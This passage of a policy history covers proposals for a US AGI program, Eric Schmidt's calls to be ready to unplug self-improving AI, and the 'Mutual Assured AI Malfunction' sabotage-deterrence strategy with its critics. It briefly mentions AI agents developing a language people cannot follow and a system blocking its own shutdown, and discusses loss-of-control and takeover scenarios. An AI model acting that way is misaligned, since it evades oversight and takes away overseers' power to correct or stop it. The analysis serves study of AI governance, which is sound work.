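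SCSP proposed new funding vehicles to "completely support" the Manhattan-style programs and also cover AI in civilian departments. A national infrastructure bank would finance data centers and the power plants they need through cheap loans, equity investments and loan guarantees. Under a guarantee, the government promises to repay the lender if the borrower fails, which encourages private lenders to fund projects they would otherwise consider too risky. This approach would reduce the immediate demand on the federal budget, but it would leave taxpayers with the losses if companies built more than they could use, a possibility SCSP did not discuss.

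### "Destroy, disrupt, or delay"

SCSP's last group of recommendations concerned security and drew on a lesson from cyber warfare. Reagan administration officials had thought early about attack and defense in computer networks, but the government organized for it too late. To avoid repeating that mistake, SCSP wanted the National Security Council to give the president options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems weaponized against the United States. Its examples were platforms for biological weapons, autonomous cyberattack systems and autonomous propaganda aimed at Americans.

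The options would apply only to systems that someone had turned into weapons against the United States, and nothing in the memo suggests attacking a rival's laboratory merely because it was close to AGI. But this limit is difficult to apply because SCSP gave no test for deciding when a general-purpose system counts as weaponized. A system that can design a vaccine may also be able to design a pathogen, and the same model can defend a network or break into one. If the test is how someone has used the system, the president may have to wait for an attack, whereas a test based on what the system could do would cover almost any AGI.

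SCSP proposed putting an AGI cluster on a military base, under a general, for national security purposes, and said the effort could "secure dominance for the next century." Officials in Beijing who read this could reasonably conclude that the system was a weapon aimed at them. By SCSP's own reasoning, they too would then want options to destroy, disrupt or delay it.

SCSP mentioned sabotage of American AGI only once, in a recommendation for cybersecurity standards that would also guard against theft and unauthorized access. Such standards might stop a hacker but would do little about a missile strike, a blockade of Taiwan's chip exports or an ultimatum, and the memo does not discuss how China might respond to the program politically or militarily. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, later treated planning for such responses as a basic requirement.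 She neither endorsed nor opposed a government-run project, but argued that its leaders would need plans for sabotage and threats of military action as the work neared completion. They would also need a nonviolent way to use their advantage that left rivals their sovereignty and did not provoke retaliation. She thought this might be impossible, in which case the project should prioritize diplomacy.

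How much risk a government should accept to reach AGI first depends largely on how much being first is worth. In Two Moonshots, a policy exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants weighed measures that would help American AI but could undermine strategic and crisis stability. They took these measures more seriously the longer they expected the advantage of being first to last. They also wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether it would last. SCSP assumed that it would, so it had no reason to weigh the program's gains against the danger of a crisis.

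The defensive recommendations were mostly about keeping others from obtaining AGI. SCSP wanted the officials who track chemical, biological and radiological weapons to cover AGI as well, and it wanted strict export controls on source code, hardware designs and training data. It also called for tighter security in laboratories and universities, and for international cooperation on AGI security, without saying whether China might take part. It told the government to find "a simple position" on open-weight models and to set clear rules for protecting model weights, but did not suggest what the position or the rules should be.

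None of this addresses an American system that its developers could not control. The memo mentions "controllable" AGI only once, when describing the aims of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. Hastings-Woodhouse, by contrast, wanted a government project to keep testing whether it could control what it was building, and wanted a board of technical experts with the legal power to stop it from training the next model. SCSP's steering committee would have had ambitious deadlines but no comparable duty.

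### Schmidt on unplugging the machine

Schmidt had been talking about loss of control. In *Mapping AI's Rapid Advance*, a 2024 interview with Nathan Gardels for Noema magazine, he described three developments that were coming together. Models would handle unlimited amounts of text at once, so a user could feed each answer back in and work through a problem in a thousand steps. Agents would form hypotheses, test them and learn from the results. Models would also write working software on request, around the clock. He expected all of this within five years.

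Schmidt worried about what would happen once agents began working together. They might develop their own language, and people would no longer understand what they were doing. "Pull the plug?" he asked. "Literally unplug the computer?" He separately described recursive self-improvement, in which a model runs by itself and keeps getting smarter, and said that he and his colleagues were not ready to discuss the resulting threats with anyone "because we don't understand them."

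Schmidt returned to the subject that December in an interview on ABC News, which Confino (2024) reported for Fortune in *Ex–Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns that when AI starts to self-improve*. Once a system can improve itself, Schmidt said, "we need to seriously think about unplugging it." He added that people would have to make sure the system could not block an attempt to shut it down. He wanted governments involved, and cited Kissinger, who had believed that technologists should not make these decisions alone. *Genesis*, a book by Schmidt, Kissinger and Craig Mundie, a former head of research at Microsoft, had appeared a month before the interview.

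Unplugging is underdeveloped as a policy. Schmidt did not say who would have the authority to do it or what degree of self-improvement should trigger it, even though AI was already helping programmers write the software used in AI research. Unplugging also works only if the system is in one place. Nobody can recall a model whose weights are on thousands of private computers, as SCSP had pointed out in its 2024 strategy. A company or country that switches off its best system also loses ground to any rival that doesn't, so a shutdown is much easier to order when the rival has agreed to do the same.

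In the Noema interview, Schmidt proposed a "no-surprise rule" under which the United States and China would tell each other before training something completely new at the frontier. He compared it to the way nuclear powers track and acknowledge missile launches so that nobody mistakes a test for an attack. He also wanted safety agreements similar to the graded containment levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. He did not expect quick results. He was taking part in unofficial talks with Chinese counterparts, and neither side had an actionable proposal. The rule would be hard to enforce, because a government that planned to surprise its rival would not announce the training run.

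### Whether chair and organization already differed

Schmidt and SCSP agreed on much. Schmidt did not object to denying China the best chips. He was more worried about open-weight models, which he expected to reach Russia, Iran and North Korea as well as China, and SCSP had also warned that adversaries could misuse them. SCSP even raised a concern similar to his about agents, warning in a footnote to its strategy that the results could be "catastrophic" if agents from different developers interact in unstable ways. But Schmidt treated this danger as the point at which people should consider stopping, while SCSP expected companies' terms of service to prevent such interactions at first.

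Schmidt and SCSP also both imagined putting powerful computers on military bases, but for different purposes. Schmidt told Gardels that the United States and China would each end up with a few extremely powerful computers on army bases, behind barbed wire and machine guns. He wanted them there because they could produce inventions too dangerous to release to competitors, or to citizens without permission. SCSP chose a base because officials could use the system easily and the military could build it fast. The two purposes are compatible in principle, but they would lead to different decisions about how many people get access and how quickly the system grows.

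Schmidt and SCSP differed most clearly on China. Schmidt wanted Washington and Beijing to warn each other about new training runs, while SCSP wanted the president to have plans for attacking hostile systems and did not propose any channel for avoiding misunderstandings. The memo was therefore narrower than both Schmidt's interviews and SCSP's 2023 report, which had called for dialogue and transparency over AI weapons.

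Some of this reflects the setting. Gardels asked Schmidt when and how to stop AI, whereas SCSP was telling an incoming administration how to win. A fuller SCSP document might have included more about safety, and Schmidt might have sounded more like SCSP in front of the transition team. He did not object to a national AGI program in either interview, and his remarks about army bases suggest that he expected the government to have a large role. Schmidt and SCSP had different priorities by January 2025, but his public rejection of a Manhattan Project for AGI, reported by Fortune, came only in March.

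### DeepSeek and the American lead

DeepSeek's V3 model, which appeared at the end of December 2024, was relevant to what both individuals and institutions had assumed about the size of the American lead. After visiting China, Schmidt had told Gardels that its companies were about two years behind. At least four of them were trying to train large models, but export controls kept them from getting the best hardware. He thought of the controls as a "cost tax" that would delay China without stopping it, because a company can do the same training on slower chips if it buys more of them.

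V3 fits the second half of this view better than the first. The controls had not stopped DeepSeek, but V3 reportedly overtook GPT-4o only about seven months after its release. That comparison understates the gap at the frontier, because OpenAI had by then released o1, a stronger model that reasons at length before it answers, but two years still looked too long an estimate.

Schmidt had said that essentially all the work he saw in China started from open Western models, so safeguards on those models, or limits on their release, might have slowed Chinese developers. But DeepSeek's V3 was itself an open-weight model, so developers anywhere could now build on a strong system from a Chinese company that American regulators did not control.

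SCSP treated V3 as a sign of how intense the competition had become, but V3 also weakens the case for SCSP's moonshots. If a company in a country with about a ninth of America's private AI investment could catch up with a leading American model in months, an American program that reached AGI first might also stay ahead for only months, rather than the century SCSP had promised.

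## March 2025: a strategy of deterrence by sabotage

Schmidt's 2023 essay in Foreign Affairs and SCSP's January 2025 memo both assumed that the first country to build AGI would gain an enormous advantage. In March 2025 Schmidt applied the same assumption to superintelligence but used it to argue against the kind of program SCSP wanted. He argued that the advantage would be too large for any rival to safely let another country get there first, so a government that openly tries should expect sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy*, after the nuclear powers' mutual assured destruction (MAD). Their strategy combined deterrence through MAIM with measures to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and a program for economic and military competition.

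Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety was the paper's lead author, and SCSP did not publish it. Alexandr Wang's company, Scale AI, had recently partnered with the US government's AI Safety Institute to test models. In *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, the Center for AI Safety introduced Schmidt as a former chief executive of Google and did not mention SCSP. The same issue announced a joint test of AI honesty from the center and Scale AI. The center also campaigned for the paper, telling policymakers to "put this strategy into action."

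### Why being first looks like a threat

*Superintelligence Strategy* predicted that superintelligence would speed up all military research at once, and it divided the possible results into two tiers. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its adversaries while leaving their nuclear weapons usable, for example with a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. A strategic monopoly would also cancel the nuclear deterrent, leaving adversaries at that state's mercy. This could happen if an AI system located every hidden submarine and mobile launcher or ran an impenetrable missile defense.

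Nobody has built any of these weapons, and superintelligence might not make them possible. But a government can have reason to act before it is sure that its deterrent will fail, because by then it may be too late. *Superintelligence Strategy* cites Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, who contemplated preventive war against the Soviet Union early in the nuclear era.

The danger could arrive quickly through an "intelligence recursion", which Superintelligence Strategy defines as fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. AI that only assists human researchers does not count. In the paper's example, a developer builds one AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace, then runs 10,000 copies of it, providing the labor of a million human researchers. Progress would not rise in proportion, because research also needs experiments, which take chips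 and time. The paper therefore also considers a tenfold speedup, which would still fit a decade of AI development into a year.

A tenfold speedup would turn a short lead into a long one. Suppose two countries are level and one starts a recursion seven months before the other, about as long as DeepSeek took to overtake GPT-4o. In those seven months it would make 70 months' worth of progress at the old pace while its rival made seven, putting it more than five years ahead. This assumes that the speedup lasts and that the rival cannot steal the results. The second assumption is doubtful, because *Superintelligence Strategy* itself describes spying on AI companies as relatively easy.

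The same speed makes a recursion hard to control. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls getting today's models to follow instructions a "tame" problem, because it has clear boundaries and a clear test of success. Steering a changing population of AI systems is a "wicked" problem, because each fix can create new difficulties and the safeguards have to change along with the systems. At ten times the normal pace, people would have about five weeks to do a year's worth of this work.

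The harder a government thinks it is racing, the more risk it will accept. *Superintelligence Strategy* contrasts the double-digit risks of catastrophe that people may tolerate in a race to superintelligence with the limit set by Arthur Compton, a physicist who helped lead the Manhattan Project. When scientists were asking whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, Compton's threshold for going ahead was a chance of about three in a million. A 10 percent risk is more than 30,000 times that limit. The physicists could also calculate whether the air would burn, but nobody has comparable equations for losing control of an AI system, so officials under pressure can choose whatever estimate lets them continue. Other countries would bear the risk without having any say in the decision.

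### Three plans the authors rejected

Hendrycks and colleagues thought three existing proposals failed to deal with this situation. Supporters of the first, which they called the hands-off strategy, want no testing requirements for AI companies, no export controls on chips and continued open release of advanced American models. These supporters argue that rules would slow innovation and let China win, and that AI helps defenders more than attackers, so rogue actors who obtain it would do little harm. Hendrycks and colleagues dismissed this plan as neither credible nor coherent from a national security perspective. They expected AI to make it easier to engineer biological weapons and attack critical infrastructure.

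The second plan is a voluntary moratorium, under which the major powers would stop developing AI either immediately or once tests revealed a hazardous ability such as hacking. *Superintelligence Strategy* objects that armed forces want those abilities. Even a signed treaty would be ineffective without a way to verify it, because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret and would carry on too. "Without the threat of force," the paper argues, states would break the treaty and some would attempt a recursion, in which AI develops better AI on its own.

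This objection is more to the moratorium's lack of enforcement than to its aim. Schmidt and his co-authors hoped MAIM would itself postpone superintelligence, so in practice they were proposing a halt to the most dangerous projects, enforced by sabotage.

The third plan is a monopoly, in which a single project controls advanced AI. The project could be an international consortium, though *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that this idea had attracted less interest from policymakers. It could also be national, like the Manhattan Project that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for. In the paper's scenario, the government uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it direct private industry, to send AI chips to a compound in the desert. Satellites could easily see the compound, and an enemy could attack it before it finished its work. Many of its top researchers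 would have to be Chinese nationals, because so much of the world's AI talent is Chinese.

*Superintelligence Strategy* described the commission's plan as a project to build superintelligence, although the commission had asked for AGI. That is a fair reading, since the commission had set a high bar for AGI. The paper's objection applies less clearly to SCSP's parallel moonshots, because SCSP defined AGI more loosely, but SCSP's talk of dominance would probably alarm Beijing as much as a desert compound would.

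### The branches of a Manhattan Project

To show where a US superintelligence project might lead, the authors drew a decision tree. It first divides according to whether China sabotages the project, then according to which country gets ahead, whether that country controls its recursion, and whether it obtains a weapon that gives it dominance. The main paths are these:

- China sabotages the project, and the conflict escalates.
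- China holds back and overtakes the United States. If it loses control of its recursion, the result is what the authors call omnicide, the death of everyone. If it keeps control and creates a superweapon, it crushes the United States.
- China holds back and the United States stays ahead. Losing control again means omnicide. With control and a superweapon, the United States crushes China. With control but no superweapon, the balance of power hardly changes, yet Beijing condemns the attempt as a bid for monopoly and the conflict escalates.

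"Superintelligence Strategy" describes extreme escalation as the typical outcome and omnicide as the worst foreseeable one. The United States gets what it wanted only if China does not sabotage the project, the United States stays ahead, it controls the recursion, and the recursion yields a superweapon. The tree assigns no probabilities, but if each condition had a 70 percent chance of being met once the earlier ones had been, all four would be met only about 24 percent of the time.

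The tree is selective. It has no path on which Beijing negotiates, or on which the project produces useful technology short of a superweapon and China tolerates it. It also shows only what happens if the United States starts a project, and a government deciding whether to start one needs to know what happens if it doesn't. "Superintelligence Strategy" says that several "AI Manhattan Projects" to build superintelligence were already underway, financed by large corporations. A rival that feared superintelligence would have much the same reason to attack a company's data center as a government's. If Washington declined to launch a federal program, it would avoid openly declaring its intent, but the companies' work would continue. The case against a Manhattan Project therefore leads to the broader question of how states might restrain any project of this kind.

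### How sabotage is supposed to deter

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state has reason to stop a rival's superintelligence project whether or not the rival can control the result. Losing control would endanger every country, and keeping it would let the rival dominate the others. The state's leaders therefore need not agree about whether anyone can control superintelligence, but they must believe that it is possible and that the rival may be close to building it.

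Hendrycks and colleagues arranged the possible responses as an escalation ladder, from the least to the most severe:

1. Espionage, to learn what a rival's AI developers are doing.
2. Covert sabotage, through insiders or hackers who quietly spoil the work.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centers or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on the same facilities.
5. Broader hostilities, including threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

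*Superintelligence Strategy* calls attacks on a rival's AI project "maiming attacks" and says physical ones are probably unnecessary. It cites Stuxnet, a computer worm aimed at Iran's nuclear enrichment program, as a precedent for covert sabotage. Stuxnet shows that a state can secretly damage a closely guarded project, but Iran continued to enrich uranium afterward, so it is a precedent for delay rather than prevention. Delay may be enough to stop one country from finishing far ahead of the others, but the attacker would have to repeat the sabotage whenever the project recovered.

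MAIM is modeled on MAD, in which a state threatens to destroy its enemy's society after a nuclear attack. Under MAIM, the state instead threatens to disable a rival's AI project before it succeeds. This smaller threat is more believable because a government can carry it out without bringing about its own destruction. But the government has to detect the project in time, whereas a nuclear attack would be obvious. "Superintelligence Strategy" presents MAIM as a second vulnerability that the great powers share, not as a replacement for MAD.

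Schmidt's 2024 remarks about unplugging self-improving AI left open who would decide to do it. Under MAIM, a rival government may do it if the system's owner will not.

"Superintelligence Strategy" argued that a state could not escape this threat by protecting its data centers. No one can currently defend an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles, which fly fast and can maneuver. Building underground would take three to five times as long as normal construction and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, diverting money from chips. Cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground would be difficult, and later expanding the site to hold ten times as many chips would be prohibitively hard. Rivals could sabotage the site during the years of construction. Even after it was finished, hackers and disloyal staff could compromise it, and rivals could threaten something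 else the state values.

The cost is less of an obstacle than it looks, because a government that expected to gain control of the world would pay several hundred billion dollars for it. The delay matters more, since a country that spends extra years digging may lose its lead to one that does not. The threat to unrelated targets would remain however well the project was protected, but it also makes the plan much more dangerous, because a state that has to threaten an enemy's other assets to stop a computer project is back in an ordinary great-power crisis, with all the usual risks.

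### Keeping the standoff stable

"Superintelligence Strategy" drew its main lesson about stability from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defenses against missiles. A superpower that could block a retaliatory strike could attack first without being destroyed in return, and its enemy, knowing this, might attack before the defenses were complete. Both countries were therefore safer if they stayed vulnerable. The paper called for similar understandings that states would not fortify large data centers. It argued that even a rumor of a fortified data center could make rivals fear that a bid for dominance was coming.

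The comparison works best for bunkers, because their construction is visible by satellite. It works less well for computer security, which is mostly invisible and which every AI company needs to keep out criminals. The same security makes it harder for foreign intelligence agencies to see what a company is doing, and MAIM relies partly on that visibility. The treaty itself ended in 2002, when the United States withdrew.

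Hendrycks and colleagues also proposed that governments make the escalation ladder clear to one another, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They wanted governments to improve their ability to disable AI projects by cyberattack, so that missiles would not be the only option. They also recommended placing large data centers far from cities, as the nuclear powers did with missile silos, to protect civilians. SCSP had recommended nearly the opposite in January, when it asked for a large AGI cluster on a military base in the Washington region.

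Rivals also need a way to tell a bid for superintelligence from a data center that runs chatbots. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggested using the threat of sabotage as leverage to obtain inspections, and compared this to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed planes over one another to check for hidden military preparations. Because a human inspector inside an AI company might learn its trade secrets, the paper suggested that AI systems could do the inspecting, an idea it called speculative but increasingly plausible. Such a system would examine the code on site and report only whether the facility was building a new destabilizing model. The paper also mentioned joint off-switches, which would let several states stop a project together.

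These measures resemble the "no-surprise rule" that Schmidt proposed in 2024. MAIM adds a penalty for secrecy and gives countries a selfish reason to be open, because a developer that lets others see its work may avoid an attack based on a mistaken guess.

SCSP's memo had asked for options for the president to attack weaponized AGI. Schmidt and his co-authors assumed that other governments would have the same options and could use them against American projects. Their strategy would also let a state act earlier, when a project threatened to give one country dominance but no one had yet weaponized the result.

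### Keeping AI from terrorists

Deterrence works on governments that have something to lose and can calculate the consequences. *Superintelligence Strategy* did not rely on deterrence against "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. For these it proposed nonproliferation, the approach that governments have used to keep nuclear, chemical and biological materials from spreading. The proposal has three parts, which deal with chips, model weights and finished AI systems.

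Under compute security, governments would treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. They would track shipments, tell allies about suspicious ones, check that owners had scrapped their obsolete chips, and update the chips' built-in software so that it reported their location. *Superintelligence Strategy* cites the Nuclear Suppliers Group, through which governments coordinate controls on nuclear exports, as one model. It justifies the focus on chips by arguing that compute largely determines what an AI model can do, and reports a correlation of more than 95 percent between the compute used to create a model and its performance on standard tests.

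That correlation overstates how much chip controls can achieve. Developers with more compute have usually also had better data and newer methods, and the correlation does not separate these effects. As methods improve, the same ability also takes fewer chips. A group that cannot afford to train a dangerous model this year may be able to in a few years, so the controls can delay access but not prevent it permanently.

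Information security means protecting model weights from theft or leaks. The executive summary sets the goal of keeping the weights from rogue actors, which is easier than keeping them from the Chinese or Russian intelligence services. This goal is also more consistent with MAIM, which depends on the great powers knowing something about one another's projects. The third part, AI security, covers safeguards in the AI systems. Developers would check who their customers are and train models to refuse harmful requests, much as companies that synthesize DNA screen orders for known pathogens.

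Export controls therefore remain in *Superintelligence Strategy*, but for a different main purpose. NSCAI and SCSP valued them mainly because they slowed China. *Superintelligence Strategy* would use them mainly to stop chips from being smuggled to terrorists and pariah states, which it considers an interest all nations share. China could in principle cooperate with such controls, whereas it has every reason to evade controls meant to hold it back. The paper does not propose selling chips freely to adversaries, though, and it criticizes the hands-off strategy for doing so. Beijing would probably recognize that a chip that reports its location to American officials would be useful against China as well as against terrorists.

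### Competing without a bid for monopoly

Much of the paper's advice on competition resembles that of the NSCAI report. "Superintelligence Strategy" predicts that AI chips will become a basis of national power because AI agents can do the work of skilled employees, which in effect turns capital into labor. A country's strength would then depend on how capable its AI systems were and how many chips it had to run them. The paper recommends that the United States manufacture advanced chips at home, since a conflict over Taiwan could cut off the supply. It also recommends making drones domestically and easing immigration for AI scientists.

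*Superintelligence Strategy* still supports military AI. It describes AI-enabled weapons as increasingly essential and recommends that the armed forces bring AI into command and control, the systems through which commanders receive information and give orders, while people keep meaningful control over them. At home, it proposes legal rules to make AI agents follow the spirit of existing law, and measures to protect political stability from inaccurate information and rapid automation.

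Schmidt had not given up on competition with China. He and his co-authors opposed trying to end it by building superintelligence first, but in the executive summary they called successful adoption of AI "a determining factor in national strength." SCSP had made a similar point in 2023.

The two kinds of competition are hard to separate because they use the same resources. A country that makes more chips, builds more data centers and recruits more researchers to strengthen its economy also becomes better able to start a recursion. A rival may not be able to tell from outside which it is preparing to do. The more successfully the United States follows the paper's advice on competition, the more it needs the inspections the paper proposes under deterrence, but in March 2025 no government had agreed to any.

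### How the standoff is supposed to end

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the standoff should not last for decades. It predicts that states would still want the benefits of more capable AI, but that under the threat of sabotage they could pursue them safely only if rivals could check what they were doing. This would push governments toward verification. Meanwhile, existing kinds of AI would spread through the economy and make countries richer. With more to lose from conflict and more to gain from trade, their leaders might move toward détente, a relaxation of tension like the one the United States and the Soviet Union reached in the 1970s.

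Hendrycks and colleagues thought that, in those conditions, states could begin an intelligence recursion together. It would proceed slowly, supervised by several countries, with a low tolerance for risk and an agreement on how to share the benefits, and it could eventually produce superintelligence. They objected to a recursion run in secret by one country that is afraid of losing, but did not argue that superintelligence should never be built.

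This ending depends on the kind of verification that *Superintelligence Strategy* criticizes a moratorium for lacking. Inspection may plausibly improve during the standoff, particularly if AI systems can do it, and states under threat of sabotage may have a stronger reason to accept it. But compute may become cheap enough for secret projects before the inspectors are ready. The economic step is also uncertain. Trade gives countries a reason to avoid conflict, but the paper also predicts that AI will shift economic power toward whoever has the most chips, and a country that is falling behind may not want détente.

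### From sabotage to the threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues posted the detailed "expert version" of the paper on March 7, 2025, and revised it on April 14. The revision changed an important sentence in the executive summary, from saying that states seeking to survive "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects" to saying that they "may threaten to sabotage destabilizing AI projects for deterrence."

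The new sentence describes a threat instead of an attack, which fits the theory better. If deterrence works, nobody has to sabotage anything, just as nuclear deterrence works when nobody launches the missiles. The new wording also narrows the range of targets, because "competing" could describe any rival's AI project, including one that only makes a better chatbot, while "destabilizing" limits the threat to projects that could upset the balance of power. Readers could have taken the March sentence as a prediction of attacks on ordinary commercial AI, or even an excuse for them.

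But the revision kept the prediction of sabotage elsewhere in the text. The April abstract still says that rivals meet a bid for AI dominance with "preventive sabotage", and the chapter on MAIM still says that a state seeking an AI monopoly must assume "competitors will maim their project before it nears completion." The revision therefore changed only the emphasis. There was good reason not to go further, because a threat deters only if the other side believes it, so the paper could not promise that the sabotage would never happen. When the Center for AI Safety announced the paper, it wrote that rivals would probably "threaten or employ preventive sabotage".

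*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published in TIME that spring, also made the case to general readers, starting from the American side. The article argued that if Beijing were about to reach superintelligence that could improve itself, American security would be in grave danger whether or not China could control the system, so Washington might rationally threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centers. Americans should therefore, it said, expect Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin to react the same way to an American project. This is more persuasive to an American audience than the decision tree, because readers who would want their own government to act can see why another government would.

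Putin's place in the example complicates the theory because, as the essay concedes, he has little chance of getting the technology first. Russia could therefore sabotage an American project without risking a comparable project of its own, and the United States would have to respond with another kind of threat. The vulnerability is mutual only between countries near the front of AI development, which in 2025 meant the United States and China. Any state with capable hackers or long-range missiles could still decide it had an interest in stopping them.

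*Superintelligence Strategy* was also inconsistent about whether MAIM already existed. Its abstract said that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture" facing the AI superpowers, but elsewhere the paper said that states still had to recognize their situation, and it listed agreements and precautions that nobody had yet adopted. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to the paper's critics that September, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) wrote more cautiously that the impulse to sabotage a rival's project "could be redirected" into deterrence if governments took the right stabilizing measures.

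## 2025 to 2026: whether threats of sabotage can deter a superintelligence project

Critics began to answer *Superintelligence Strategy* within a week. On March 13, 2025, RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) published *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, and specialists in AI policy and safety followed in April. Most agreed that a race to superintelligence would be dangerous but doubted that threats of sabotage would prevent one.

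Delaney's December 2025 review of the debate, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), separates two claims that the paper made about MAIM. The first is a prediction that rivals will threaten or attack a superintelligence project and that its owner will hold back. The second is a recommendation that governments make this standoff more likely and more stable. The objections do not weaken both claims equally. Showing that China would never dare attack an American data center would refute the prediction, but showing that attacks would escalate out of control would only give a reason to dislike the predicted outcome.

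### Seeing what a rival is doing

A state can sabotage only a project it knows about. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argued that the United States and China would misjudge each other's progress. Intelligence agencies can track chips and data centers, which are large and physical. But new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data may matter just as much and are much harder to see from outside. His example was DeepSeek's R1, a model released in January 2025 that cost far less to develop than leading American models and surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations.

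If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, Washington might mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and attack. It might also fail to notice that Chinese researchers had found a powerful new design until it was too late. Arnold expected the second mistake to look so much worse that each government would be tempted to attack early, especially because it knew its rival was reasoning the same way. He added that spies who can measure a rival's progress may also be able to steal the work, so the spying that MAIM requires could speed up the race.

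Hendrycks and Khoja replied that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not governments adopt MAIM. They also thought that governments could already see a good deal, because most AI companies had lax security and intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology. The first point is fair about the risk of war. But deterrence requires a government both to fear attack and to believe that its rival will leave it alone if it holds back. A rival that cannot tell a cloud service from a superintelligence project cannot credibly promise that.

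Inspections would help, and *Superintelligence Strategy* proposed using the threat of sabotage to obtain them. David Abecassis argued that this was circular in *Refining MAIM*, an April 2025 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with loss of control over AI. To threaten a rival for exceeding a limit, a state must be able to see when the rival exceeds it, but the state gets inspections only after the threat has worked. Espionage eases this problem somewhat, since a government can base its first threats on what its spies report and press for inspections later.

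Whether a rival has time to respond depends on how long an intelligence recursion would take. Abecassis noted that some people expect one to move too fast for rivals to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that in most projections it would take months to years to produce superintelligence. Delaney pointed out that a very slow recursion would also be a problem for MAIM, because rivals could keep up and nobody would gain a strategic monopoly worth attacking to prevent.

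### Drawing the line

Even a well-informed government has to decide what it will not tolerate. Hendrycks has suggested an intelligence recursion as a red line. Abecassis thought this came too late, because a decisive weapon might follow a recursion very quickly. An earlier line is hard to place because a model trained to write better software also becomes more useful for AI research, and developers can extend its abilities after training in ways they did not foresee. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* (2025), called this a "salami slicing problem", in which the builder advances in steps that each seem too small to justify a war.

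Hendrycks and Khoja agreed that a threshold as loose as "AGI" would not work, but argued that deterrence does not need a precise one. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, but no rival has taken down the American power grid. Governments could clarify their limits through continuing talks, and if talks failed, a rival could use a first small act of sabotage to signal that the builder had gone too far.

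But the power grid is an easier case than AI research. Everyone would know at once if the grid failed, whereas companies hand research over to AI gradually. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) wrote that the crucial role of AI coding agents in AI engineering was arguably an early stage of an intelligence explosion. It would be hard to say exactly when a rival should have objected.

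Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, distinguished between deterring a state from developing a capability and deterring it from using one. She thought governments might be able to deter use in particular situations. To deter development, they would have to describe a technology that nobody has seen and find reliable signs that a rival was close to it. She allowed that credible threats against energy supplies, chips and data centers might influence a rival. Her distinction counts against MAIM, which has to work at the development stage because a state that already has a superintelligence may be impossible to deter.

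### Moving out of reach

In 2025 the most advanced AI training was vulnerable to sabotage because it took place in a few very large data centers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expected that better algorithms and chips, along with methods for spreading training across many sites, would eventually let developers push past the 2025 frontier without a huge cluster. Sabotage could then slow AI progress but not halt it permanently.

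Large sites may also become harder to hack, especially if their owners use many AI systems to find and fix bugs. If cyberattacks and insider sabotage stopped working, a rival would have only missiles left, and the escalation ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy* would lose the lower rungs that make MAIM look moderate.

Hendrycks and Khoja replied that frontier projects still needed billions of dollars' worth of hardware, which was slow and costly to protect, as *Superintelligence Strategy* had argued. They added that the supply chains for the best chips were so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. This is a good answer for the near term, but it gets weaker as projects need less hardware. Hendrycks and Khoja hoped only to hold off destabilizing projects "for some years" while states built a system they could verify.

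Persuading governments to stay vulnerable on purpose may be harder. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, explains that only a narrow range of security at the main projects would work. It must be strong enough to keep AI from spreading to terrorists and other non-state groups, but weak enough for rival states to see each other's progress and interfere with it. Delaney concludes that a government that wants MAIM should not pursue the highest level of cybersecurity.

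Several proposals published in 2026 would instead have the United States protect its AI projects from attack. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, includes a national strategy to deter the theft and sabotage of American AI, with commitments to specific responses such as economic sanctions. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) proposed making the AI ecosystem resilient enough that conflict would not disrupt American progress. If the United States follows this advice, an attack on an American project will be less likely to work and more likely to be punished.

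### What a delay is worth

Successful sabotage might not achieve much. Abecassis observed that developers monitor training closely, so they would probably notice interference and restore an earlier saved version of the model. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 percent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have damaged. In the tabletop exercises he knew of, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other covertly, and both slowed down but kept building. He had not seen a scenario in which even physical strikes stopped AI development. He acknowledged that the sample was small, and players in an exercise also have less to fear than real leaders.

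Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which persuades a rival that its attempt will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens to make it suffer for trying. Denial tends to be more stable. But if sabotage only causes delay, it denies the builder very little, and Abecassis expected states to turn to punishment, including attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Rehman and colleagues argued that a country loses its program whether it halts the program itself or a rival destroys it. If obeying the threat leaves the builder about as badly off as defying it, the builder may as well continue.

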